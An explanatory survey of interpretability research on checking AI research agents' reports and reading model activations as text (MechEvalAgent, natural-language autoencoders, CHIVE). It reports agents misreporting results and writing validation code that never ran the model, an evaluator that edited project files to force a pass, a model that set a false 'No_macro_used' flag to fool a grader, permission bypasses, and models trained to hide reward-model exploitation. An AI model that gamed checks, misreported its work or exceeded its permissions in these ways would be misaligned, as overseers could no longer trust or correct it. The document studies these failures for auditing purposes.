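Both systems did better than random grouping but worse than the human experts on most tasks. Results varied a lot between runs, and the agent's best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, well above the published one. Groupings with higher swap scores tended to agree more with the published groups. The rank correlation was 0.32 to 0.74 on four tasks but 0.03 on the Pythia-160M task. Someone with several runs and no published grouping to compare them with could use the swap score to choose among them, though it would not have helped on that task.

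The swap score uses real interventions, but it tests only the grouping. An agent that grouped the name mover heads together but wrongly described them as counting commas would still get a perfect score. Heads that barely affect a task also look alike, because swapping them changes little. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept and say it does not address all the problems with replication.

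### Rerunning the work

Someone has to open an agent's files to find out whether it ran the experiments in its report, because neither the published answers nor the swaps can show this. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) automated this job with MechEvalAgent, a set of evaluators built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It takes a project's plan, code, data, report and a guide to the code, and goes through a yes-or-no checklist with three dimensions.

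*Coherence* covers whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code carries out the plan, whether the effects are large enough to matter, whether the report justifies its choices and conclusions, and whether it gives any measure of uncertainty. For agents' work, it also covers whether the agent did what it was asked.

The *reproducibility* check starts by testing whether the code runs and computes what it should. A fresh session then repeats the experiments without seeing the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. A separate evaluator compares the two sets of results and allows a deviation of up to 5%.

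*Generalizability* covers whether the finding holds on a new model or new data, and whether a new method works on a similar task. One successful example is enough, and the evaluator has three attempts to find one.

Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an agent had tried to replicate a known result. In another ten, an agent had worked on an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories that human researchers had released with their papers. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times, and an item counted as failed if it failed in any of the three evaluations.

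More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures make the problems look worse than they were. The most common coherence failure was missing measures of uncertainty, which affected 80% of projects, including all 20 by agents, and so seems to account for the entire coherence figure. Poor justification and departures from the plan each affected 23.3% of projects, and negligible effects affected 6.7%. The average failure rate over the five coherence checks was 27.3%, which implies that only one of the 30 projects failed the remaining check, for conclusions that contradicted the recorded results.

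Many of the reproducibility failures were ordinary programming errors, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, which agents often fixed in the next block of code. A failed check therefore doesn't mean that the finding is false, and the individual cases are more informative than the totals.

### Claims that the files contradicted

The one contradiction came from an agent that was replicating the IOI circuit. Its code measured how much of the model's preference for the right name survived in the circuit:

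performance retained = 100 × (average logit difference for the circuit) / (logit difference for the full model)

If the circuit fully explained the behaviour, the result would be about 100%. The agent got −4.2%, which means the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name, yet the agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating published findings from its training data, which would fit with Claude's ability to recite this circuit.

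In another project, an agent looked for the circuit that recognises unanswerable questions. It ran a good control, comparing the ablation of its circuit with a random ablation. Ablating the circuit had 0.73 times the effect of the random ablation, but the agent still claimed that the circuit was important, despite this evidence against it. The human reviewer wrote only that the justification was insufficient, while MechEvalAgent cited the 0.73 ratio.

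In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk given while the project was still under way, Chenhao Tan (2025) described an agent whose validation code for an IOI-style problem never ran the target model. The code only checked whether each component was in the list of components the agent had started from, so a random selection from that list would have passed.

Tan also described agents that reported ablations with no corresponding code, or claimed causal validation based on non-causal checks. In *MechEvalAgent*, a blog post on the project, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) attribute such cases to agents knowing words like "ablation", "patching" and "causality" but not what the procedures involve. If that is right, telling an agent to "run causal validation" won't help much unless the instructions also specify which intervention to run, what to compare it with and what result would count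 against the hypothesis.

A report can also be vague about scope. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its acronym circuit without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full dataset. The omission didn't make the agent's result look better, but it would have misled readers about how much evidence there was. The human reviewer had found no problem with this project.

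Human reviewers also caught errors that MechEvalAgent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, an agent reported a support value of +0.13 for a neuron as if it applied to the whole task, although the value came from translation alone. Alfaqeeh and colleagues call this kind of error misattribution. Rerunning the code would not expose it, because the code does produce 0.13.

The human-written repositories passed 78.9% of checks, only slightly more than the agents' projects, which passed about 75%. One human repository, from a paper on removing concepts from language models, had no code for two of the paper's evaluations. The researchers may have run them, but nobody else can check them from the repository. Another contained a notebook that would not open because of a missing bracket. Four of the ten gave no measure of uncertainty for their main results. All the generalizability failures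 were in human repositories, partly because their code was often specific to one type of model.

### Reading the code as well as running it

Rerunning an agent's code can confirm the number in its report without confirming that the code does what the report describes. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked for both in 96 machine-learning projects by research agents. The numbers in 33 projects could be reproduced, but in eight of those 33 the code did not match the report. In one project with such a mismatch, the agent credited an improvement to one technique when the code implemented another. Similarly, an interpretability agent could patch the wrong layer, and every rerun would return the same effect size.

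A reader can spot some overclaims without running anything. *FactReview* (2026) describes a paper on generating 3D city scenes that credits one module most for image quality. In the paper's own ablation, removing that module worsened the quality score by 4.49 points, while removing a different one worsened it by 15.38. An agent that handles evidence carefully at one step may not do so at the next. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), an agent correctly rejected a false hint that the researchers had planted, then defended its choice of measurement with three claims that its own tables contradicted.

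Other claims fail because the agent never ran the comparison they depend on. *Beyond Execution* (2026) reports methodological shortcuts in 17 of 30 reproductions of well-known machine-learning results. In one, the main claim was that a method is faster than its predecessor, but the agent had not run the predecessor. An interpretability agent that steers with a chosen direction but never with a random one is also missing a comparison it needs.

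*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that 77% of Kimi Code's papers did not match their code or results, compared with 31% for Claude Code and 5% for Codex. Reviewers who could see the files gave all three agents lower average scores.

These checks need usable files, which are often missing. Of the 28 papers with code that *FactReview* covers, only eight yielded valid evidence from a rerun for at least one claim. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that 83% of 24 research systems had public code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

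### How reliable is the evaluator?

MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of checklist items. Agreement fell to about 45% on average for two restricted versions, one given only the final report and one that could read the code but not run it. Both marked too many items as failed, partly because yes-or-no answers force an evaluator to judge a claim sound or faulty even when it cannot verify the claim. Shen and colleagues' system has a separate verdict, "Blocked", for cases where a missing file or a broken download prevents the check.

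The 80% figure is less impressive than it looks, because most items pass. Human reviewers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, missed 20 and reported 51 that the humans had not. If each failure is one checklist item, MechEvalAgent disagreed with the humans on 71 items, while an evaluator that passed everything would disagree on 87. Better evidence for MechEvalAgent is that it found 77% of the failures that humans found, and that some of its additional findings, like the 20 acronym examples, were clearly real.

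Not all 51 were equally serious. MechEvalAgent and the humans agreed least on whether code was redundant, matching in only 30% to 40% of projects. MechEvalAgent flagged blocks of code that an agent had copied to run on new inputs, and the humans did not. This item could account for about 20 of the 71 disagreements, and redundant code has no bearing on whether a causal claim is true.

The human evidence in the comparison is limited. The reviewers were three of the paper's own authors, and only one assessed each project, so we can't tell how often two humans would have agreed. The same three people rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's reasoning above 4.7 out of 5, though their own team had built the system. Reviewing a project took 2.2 hours on average, which explains why there were so few reviewers and reviews.

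MechEvalAgent also had some of the faults it was supposed to detect. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its file access and using version control to catch changes. They also saw it play down negative evidence, run selected functions when it should have rerun the exact code, and alter copied code without saying so. Sometimes it marked a correction as redundant even while explaining that the code fixed an earlier error. The researchers describe a general reluctance to give negative feedback, and say that stricter prompts nearly stopped it from editing files and playing down evidence. An evaluator that leans towards passing work would be a particular concern if developers used its verdicts to train other agents.

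The checklist has no item specifically about whether an intervention supports each causal claim. An unsupported causal claim and an unexplained choice of threshold can both fail for poor justification, and the failure rate combines the two. A more specific item would require the evaluator to find the intervention in the code for each causal sentence in the report and compare its effect with that of a control.

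Tan ended his summary of the project by admitting that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an evaluator like MechEvalAgent. Researchers could at least partly do so by planting faults in a sound project and counting how often the evaluator detects them. They could delete the ablation from the code while leaving the claim in the report, or replace a validation step with one that always passes. They would also need to include unaltered projects, because an evaluator that failed every project would catch every planted fault.

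## Text readings of a model's activations as evidence of causes

Most of an interpretability agent's tools return numbers or lists of words that the agent has to interpret. Two newer tools return sentences. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation, and an activation oracle answers questions about one. Their output already sounds like an explanation, so an agent can put it in a report without running an experiment.

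### What the two tools learn to do

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation h and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, AR, sees only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

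loss = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had seen the original text but not the activation. They told Opus to list the features a model would use to predict the next word, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. The readings sound like accounts of a model's thoughts partly because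 the verbalizer first learned from another model's guesses about those thoughts. Later training made the readings more informative. The FVE rose from its starting value of between 0.3 and 0.4, and the readings got better at recovering facts the researchers could check, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it.

An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers. In one training example, a user tells a model to work a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response. The oracle receives an activation from that conversation and has to say how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer mentions the paradoxes. An investigator can ask an oracle about a specific property, but the question may suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings shifted scores by up to 10%, such as replacing "Why did the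 assistant answer with this?" with a question about ethical concern. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented a rationale about memorable brand names. The researchers say their minimal training recipe probably made both problems worse.

Neither tool's training measures how an activation affects the model's output. As with labels scored on predicted activations, a reading that mentions danger would earn the same reward whether later layers ignore that information or use it to refuse a request. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and may be good at guessing what the later layers will do, but the reward doesn't measure whether those guesses are right. Still, a reading can reveal something the model never wrote down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, and this can help an investigator decide where to intervene.

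### False statements in the readings

Some statements in the readings are false. When Claude Opus 4.6 had read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and was about to write a rhyming line, the readings mentioned a rabbit. They also quoted earlier text that did not exist, including "Here is a verse that's short and sweet."

To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and judge the claims that could be checked against the text. A substantial share were false, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, the NLA's reading of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were true more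 often than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim from a reading usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

The paper notes that these checks cover only claims about the input text. A claim such as "the model believes this is a test" can't be checked against that text. Repetition across neighbouring activations may also be a weaker guide for such claims, because these activations share a lot of information and the verbalizer could misread them all in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

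### Corroborating the case studies

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check their main case studies. For the couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a reading, changed related words too, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then steered Opus 4.6 along the difference between the two activations. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time. Because the edited text contained "mouse", the direction might simply have promoted that word.

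A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readings, which did not name odd numbers as the answer, and steered with the resulting direction at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random direction. This is interventional evidence that the direction affects the choice. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

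The paper states that the readings "suggest" a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", and relies on steering for causal evidence. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes the stronger claim that NLAs "show Claude planning possible rhymes in advance". A reader who saw only the announcement would not know how much of the support came from a separate steering experiment.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The readings referred to Russian well before the reply, and before the word "vodka" in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the word was not necessary for the switch. The readings led them to suspect faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found such data. This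 is good evidence for such a specific hypothesis, but the direct test would be to retrain the model without the data and see whether the switching stops.

In one case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The readings suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. They supported the first conclusion with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each feature affects an answer. The answer the model had already computed had a larger estimated effect on its response than the tool's answer did. An auditing agent that searched the readings for "deception" could easily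 have reported a motive that this evidence does not support.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether readings can detect unspoken awareness of being evaluated. In a scenario that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, one reading contained "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had written nothing like this. The researchers compared tests with real use, steered the model towards and away from awareness, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The readings generally changed as expected. They indicated awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed it. The rate was 4% in a comparison sample of real coding sessions.

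These experiments vary how likely the model is to suspect a test, then check the readings. They support the claim that the readings track the suspicion, but they don't test whether the suspicion stopped the model from blackmailing anyone. Testing that requires changing the suspicion itself and measuring the behaviour, as Anthropic did when it steered Sonnet 4.5.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

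To find out whether readings help explain behaviour, researchers need cases in which they know what changes it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, produced thousands of them in August 2026. Their system is called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. One case concerns a function in a script that a user had asked about:

`randomNum(max, min)` returns `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`

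For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B said that the range was 2 to 9. CHIVE investigates such a mistake in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses.
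3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Renaming `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` cut the error to 1 of 30. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered it, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation.

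The explanation was that Gemma relied too heavily on the parameter names instead of following the arithmetic. Renaming the parameters reduced the error rate from 87% to 3%, which is strong evidence that the names affect the answer. Karvonen and colleagues say their explanations concern only the model's behaviour, not its internal computation. They also expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to omit important causes, so their evaluations use only the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers.

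Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. A claim states that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false if it was at most 15. Leaving out the results in between makes the labels more reliable. With 30 responses to each version of a prompt, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 13 points, so a measured change of 28 or 32 points would not show whether the real change is at least 30.

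A "false" claim can therefore involve an edit with a small real effect. The false claims are also plausible, since each one is a hypothesis the investigator chose to test. For the evaluation, language-model judges removed edits that changed several things at once. They also removed behaviours too unstable to explain, such as a story's hero changing name from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. The main results were similar without these filters.

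### Do readings help predict the effect of an edit?

Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor agent a transcript and one claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. A baseline predictor had only the transcript. Other predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

- an activation oracle, which the agent could question about any segment of the transcript;
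- an NLA, which described the activations at up to 32 tokens per call;
- a sparse autoencoder, which listed the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with their labels.

None of the tools improved on the baseline for either target model, Gemma-3-27B-IT or Qwen3-8B. The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools still didn't help after the researchers varied the number of calls and tokens, rewrote the prompts by hand, and left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to find better prompts and settings for each tool.

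The predictors did use the tools' output. In the `randomNum` case, an NLA reading described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor see that the names were misleading. But in other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which offset the gains.

The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but both were usually visible in the transcript already. According to a language-model judge, the NLA's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit did change the behaviour. The predictor therefore had to infer causes from correlational cues, such as a concept appearing near the tokens where the behaviour occurred.

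A higher percentage would not necessarily be better. NLAs make false statements about text that anyone can check, and a causal sentence from one would need the same scrutiny as any other. But the low percentage does indicate where the overclaiming comes from. When an agent with an NLA reports that a concept drove a behaviour, the causal part of the claim almost certainly came from the agent.

Karvonen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the result. Activations alone may not contain enough information, in which case tools would need to examine the model's weights or circuits. The information may be there but current tools may fail to extract it, or agents may need better ways of using the tools. The evaluation can't distinguish these possibilities. It is also unknown how high a perfect predictor would score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the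 edit.

### Where the same tools do help

These kinds of tools have helped in audits of models that researchers had trained to hide something, including the models in a benchmark called AuditBench. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught the Haiku model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes.

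Auditing agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and found readings that referred to known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoder produced features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA mainly helped agents link the habits to a common source, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

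Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to where the cause appears. Fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour tends to leave concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt. If "reward model" keeps appearing in readings of a chocolate recipe, an agent has an obvious lead. In the `randomNum` case, the cause was already in the prompt, along with dozens of other details that might have mattered, so a reading that mentioned the parameter names gave an agent little reason to single them out.

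The audit was also graded on a different kind of claim. A report succeeded if it established that the target knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers had built the target so that this knowledge caused its behaviour, and a reading that revealed the knowledge therefore also pointed to the cause. On an unfamiliar model, the same reading would show at most that the model had the knowledge, not that the knowledge caused its behaviour.

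### Suggesting hypotheses

A defender of NLAs can accept the CHIVE result but reply that CHIVE tests the wrong skill. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by other means. A CHIVE predictor receives a hypothesis and only has to judge it. In the Russian case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question to a supervised tool would have led them to the same observation.

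Karvonen and colleagues examined the four published case studies in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour. These were the language switching, the ignored calculator, the planned rhyme, and a case in which Opus 4.6 kept repeating a wrong answer after reasoning its way to the right one. They described each behaviour without mentioning its cause, and found that Opus could guess the cause from the description alone. They conclude that these cases are weak evidence that NLAs provide hypotheses an investigator would otherwise miss.

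Earlier work supports two of the cases. Anthropic researchers had already found rhyme planning in an earlier Claude model by other methods, and before using the NLA they had suspected that the repeated wrong answer came from memorising a mislabelled maths problem.

Four cases are too few to settle the matter. A behaviour is also easier to describe clearly once its cause is known, because the cause shows which details matter. A reading might still be useful if it moved the right hypothesis from tenth place on a list to first. A fairer test would give unsolved cases, which CHIVE could supply, to investigators with and without an NLA, and count how many experiments each group needs to find an edit that changes the behaviour.

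### Why the predictors could not intervene

The predictors could read activations but could not change them or edit the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues imposed these limits because an agent that could edit the prompt would run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and steering or patching could come close to that. The result therefore doesn't apply to agents that use a reading to choose an intervention and then carry it out, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the couplet and the even numbers.

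A high score would have no practical use in itself, because anyone who can sample from the target model can run the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues defend the evaluation as a proxy for harder questions for which there may be no clean edit, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behaviour. They accept that the proxy may be imperfect, because most CHIVE behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. More complex behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations that the tools can read more easily. They still regard failure on simple, checkable cases as a bad sign for the harder ones.

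### Claims about beliefs in system cards

Developers rely on these tools in system cards, the documents that describe a model and its safety tests. In a post accompanying their paper, Karvonen and colleagues discuss two statements from recent cards. According to one, a model that got round its permissions regarded this as "a legitimate strategy". According to the other, a model wrote code to clean up after itself and was aware that this code hid its misbehaviour.

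Each statement suggests what the model would have done otherwise, even though neither contains the word "cause". If the model bypassed its permissions because it thought this was legitimate, it might have stopped once it understood that the bypass was forbidden. The first statement is reassuring only if that is true. A reading of the activations could support the claim that the model represented the bypass as legitimate, but an intervention is needed to predict what the model would have done if it hadn't.

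Investigators also often take readings after the model has acted, and a representation of a deception that has already happened may be very different from an intention to deceive. The cards rarely report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tool added. Karvonen and colleagues suggest separating what was visible in the transcript from what only the tool revealed.

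One of Anthropic's own cases shows how this could work. Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and set a variable called `No_macro_used` to `True`. The NLA readings described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, which the model never said. A report that kept to the evidence might read:

> The script uses a macro but contains a variable stating that it does not. Both facts are visible in the transcript. NLA readings describe the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, and the model's written output does not mention this. We did not test whether the model would still have set the variable if it had not expected a grader.

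To test the last point, an investigator could change the prompt to make clear that nobody would grade the script, or steer the model away from the idea of a grader. Either change could have side effects, such as making the model less careful about the rest of the task. Karvonen and colleagues recognise that a clean test is often hard to design. Until the tools do better on evaluations like theirs, they advise treating causal claims based on the tools' output as "suggestive evidence". They have a stake in the tools, since Karvonen led the work that introduced activation oracles and the three other authors helped to develop NLAs.

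Anthropic is nevertheless using such tools more. Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work, towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that turn activations into text, though the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

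A monitor can be useful on associational evidence alone. If certain readings reliably accompany misbehaviour, people can use them to choose which transcripts to check, even if the concept in the reading did not cause the behaviour. The association may not hold when the model or its users change, so developers have to keep checking it. The team also investigates incidents, and Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which "contextual factors drove its decisions". CHIVE was built to answer causal questions like the second. If investigators can recreate the incident safely, they can change one factor at a time and measure how often the model repeats the behaviour.

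## Training models on the measured effects of prompt edits

Each CHIVE investigation of an unexpected behaviour produces a set of measured results and a written explanation. Karvonen and colleagues used both as training data. Training a model to predict whether a prompt edit would change its behaviour worked much better than training one to write the explanation.

### Outcomes and explanations as labels

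In the `randomNum` case, renaming two parameters nearly eliminated Gemma's mistake about the function's range. This result is valid whoever proposed the edit and whatever they expected to find, though a weak investigator may choose less interesting edits. A language model still has to judge whether each response shows the behaviour, but the yes-or-no question is the same before and after the edit.

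The written explanation goes further than the experiments. The report on this case attributes the error mainly to the names "max" and "min", which it says create "a semantic prior that overrides my own mathematical reasoning". The edits show that the names matter, but none of them tested whether such a prior overrides reasoning inside the model. The report also lists as "refuted" the idea that the model was avoiding mention of a bug to stay helpful, because the error still occurred 43% of the time when the user asked for bugs. But the original rate was 87%, so the request roughly halved the error rate, and a model trained on this text would learn to treat a 44-point drop as a refutation.

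A yes-or-no claim leaves less room for such mistakes. In simplified wording, one claim from the same case is:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The response treats `max` as the top of the function's output range |
| Baseline | About 87% of responses to the original prompt |
| Edit | Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, and change nothing else |
| Claim | The edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points |
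| Correct answer | Yes |

The model sees its own conversation followed by the claim, and training rewards only the one-word answer. That answer gives no reason, so training doesn't teach the model to give unsupported ones. Karvonen and colleagues leave out changes between 15 and 50 points, so the bug-finding result would not appear as a claim. The labels contain some noise. To save money, the researchers sampled only 10 responses per prompt for the training data, so the standard error of a measured change can be as large as 22 points.

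### Results on new investigations

Karvonen and colleagues trained two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Claude Opus ran 28,330 investigations of the smaller model for about $26,000. The larger model investigated itself, so no improvement could come simply from a stronger investigator's knowledge. Each model trained on roughly 37,000 to 40,000 claims, half of them true.

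The test claims came from investigations that the models had not seen. Some used WildChat conversations, like the training data, and others used a new source, PETRI, in which one model leads another through scenarios designed to reveal risky behaviour. Both trained models did substantially better than their untrained versions on both sources. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same transcripts and claims, and measured each model's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one. The trained models came within 0.03 of Opus on every set. On WildChat, the differences were −0.001 for the 8B model and +0.013 for the 397B model, both too small to distinguish from zero.

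Without the filters that remove vague or unstable cases, the trained models were slightly ahead of Opus on WildChat, by 0.015 and 0.033. Most of this advantage came from behaviours whose causes were hard to state precisely. Training therefore brought an 8-billion-parameter model to the level of a frontier model reading the same transcript, but not clearly beyond it.

### Results on planted hints

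The hint tests were further from the training data. In one, a user asked for a moral verdict on a Reddit post and gave their own opinion first. In the other, a multiple-choice exam question came with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The model's answer agreed with the cue in every test case, and the question was whether removing the cue would change that answer. The first figure in each cell below is how often a model said yes when removing the cue did change the answer, and the second is how often it said yes when removing the cue did not.

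| Target and cue | Untrained | Trained | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

These rates imply that average accuracy over the two tests rose from 50% to 76% for the 8B model and from about 55% to 64% for the 397B model, even though neither had trained on hints. Opus reached 80% and 72% on the same cases, but it had some help on the exam questions because the cues that made no difference more often pointed to the correct answer. After training, the 8B model still claimed an effect for more than half of the exam cues that had none, and the 397B model missed most of the opinions that had changed its verdict.

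### Do models know themselves better than outsiders do?

A model might predict its own behaviour using information about its internal state that no outsider has (privileged access), or it might learn from the data how it tends to behave, as any other model could. Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated the experiment with claims about Llama. They found no evidence of privileged access, since in both cases the other model predicted as well as the model itself. This suggests that a separate investigator could learn just as much from these records, which is encouraging for interpretability agents.

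Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find privileged access on narrower tasks, using Qwen3-8B and an 8B Llama model. In one task, the explainer had to predict whether removing a hint such as "Hint: A" from an exam question would change Qwen's answer, and to what. The labels came from removing the hint and recording Qwen's answer. The trained Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the trained Llama and 8.9% for an untrained Qwen.

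The labels for a second task came from activation patching. The researchers patched an activation from a prompt such as "Rome is the capital of" into Qwen's run on "Paris is the capital of" and recorded the new answer. Qwen predicted 64.0% of these outcomes exactly, compared with 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% for the untrained model. These labels measure p(y | do(h)), the effect of changing the model's internals, which prompt edits can't measure.

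In a third task, which used no intervention, the explainer learned to describe features by training on descriptions chosen by simulation score. Its fluent feature descriptions look as causal to a reader as its predictions about patches, but it learned only the patch predictions from causal evidence. Li and colleagues say that people must still check all such outputs with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

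Training also changes the model, so labels that describe its original behaviour can become outdated. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this with labels that recorded the effect of removing a hint or a system prompt. One system prompt framed a moral dilemma, and others gave the user a role, such as fiction writer, that might affect whether the model refused a request. During training, the researchers penalised changes in the model's ordinary behaviour, but some still occurred. When the old labels and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on the three tasks. Without the penalty, the predictions fitted the old labels better.

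Developers may therefore not need to rerun every experiment as a model changes. Even labels from Llama worked to some extent for Qwen, although the share of predictions that matched Qwen's own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%. But the method needs behaviour that varies. If a model refuses nearly every harmful prompt, the correct answer is nearly always "would not change", so the model can succeed by always giving that answer. This is a problem for auditors, who often look for rare behaviour. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue.

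Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result on privileged access differs. The effect may be fragile, or a model may need more data on a broad range of behaviours before it can use any private information. They also penalised changes in the model's ordinary behaviour, which kept that behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve the model's predictions.

### Training on written explanations

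An explanation could be more useful than a yes or no, because it might name a cause nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained both Qwen models to answer "why did you do that?" with a full report. Each report gave the behaviour and its rate, the supported causes and the experiments behind them, the rejected hypotheses, and a conclusion. They trained the 8B model on 21,780 reports and the 397B model on 33,922.

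Five other models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, served as simulators to test the explanations. Each simulator predicted the effects of prompt edits, first from the transcript alone and then with the target's explanation added. Explanations from the untrained targets did not help. Explanations from the trained targets helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained targets' explanations contained confident, specific predictions about what an edit would do, and these were often wrong. The strong simulators could already predict well from the transcript, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to make their predictions worse.

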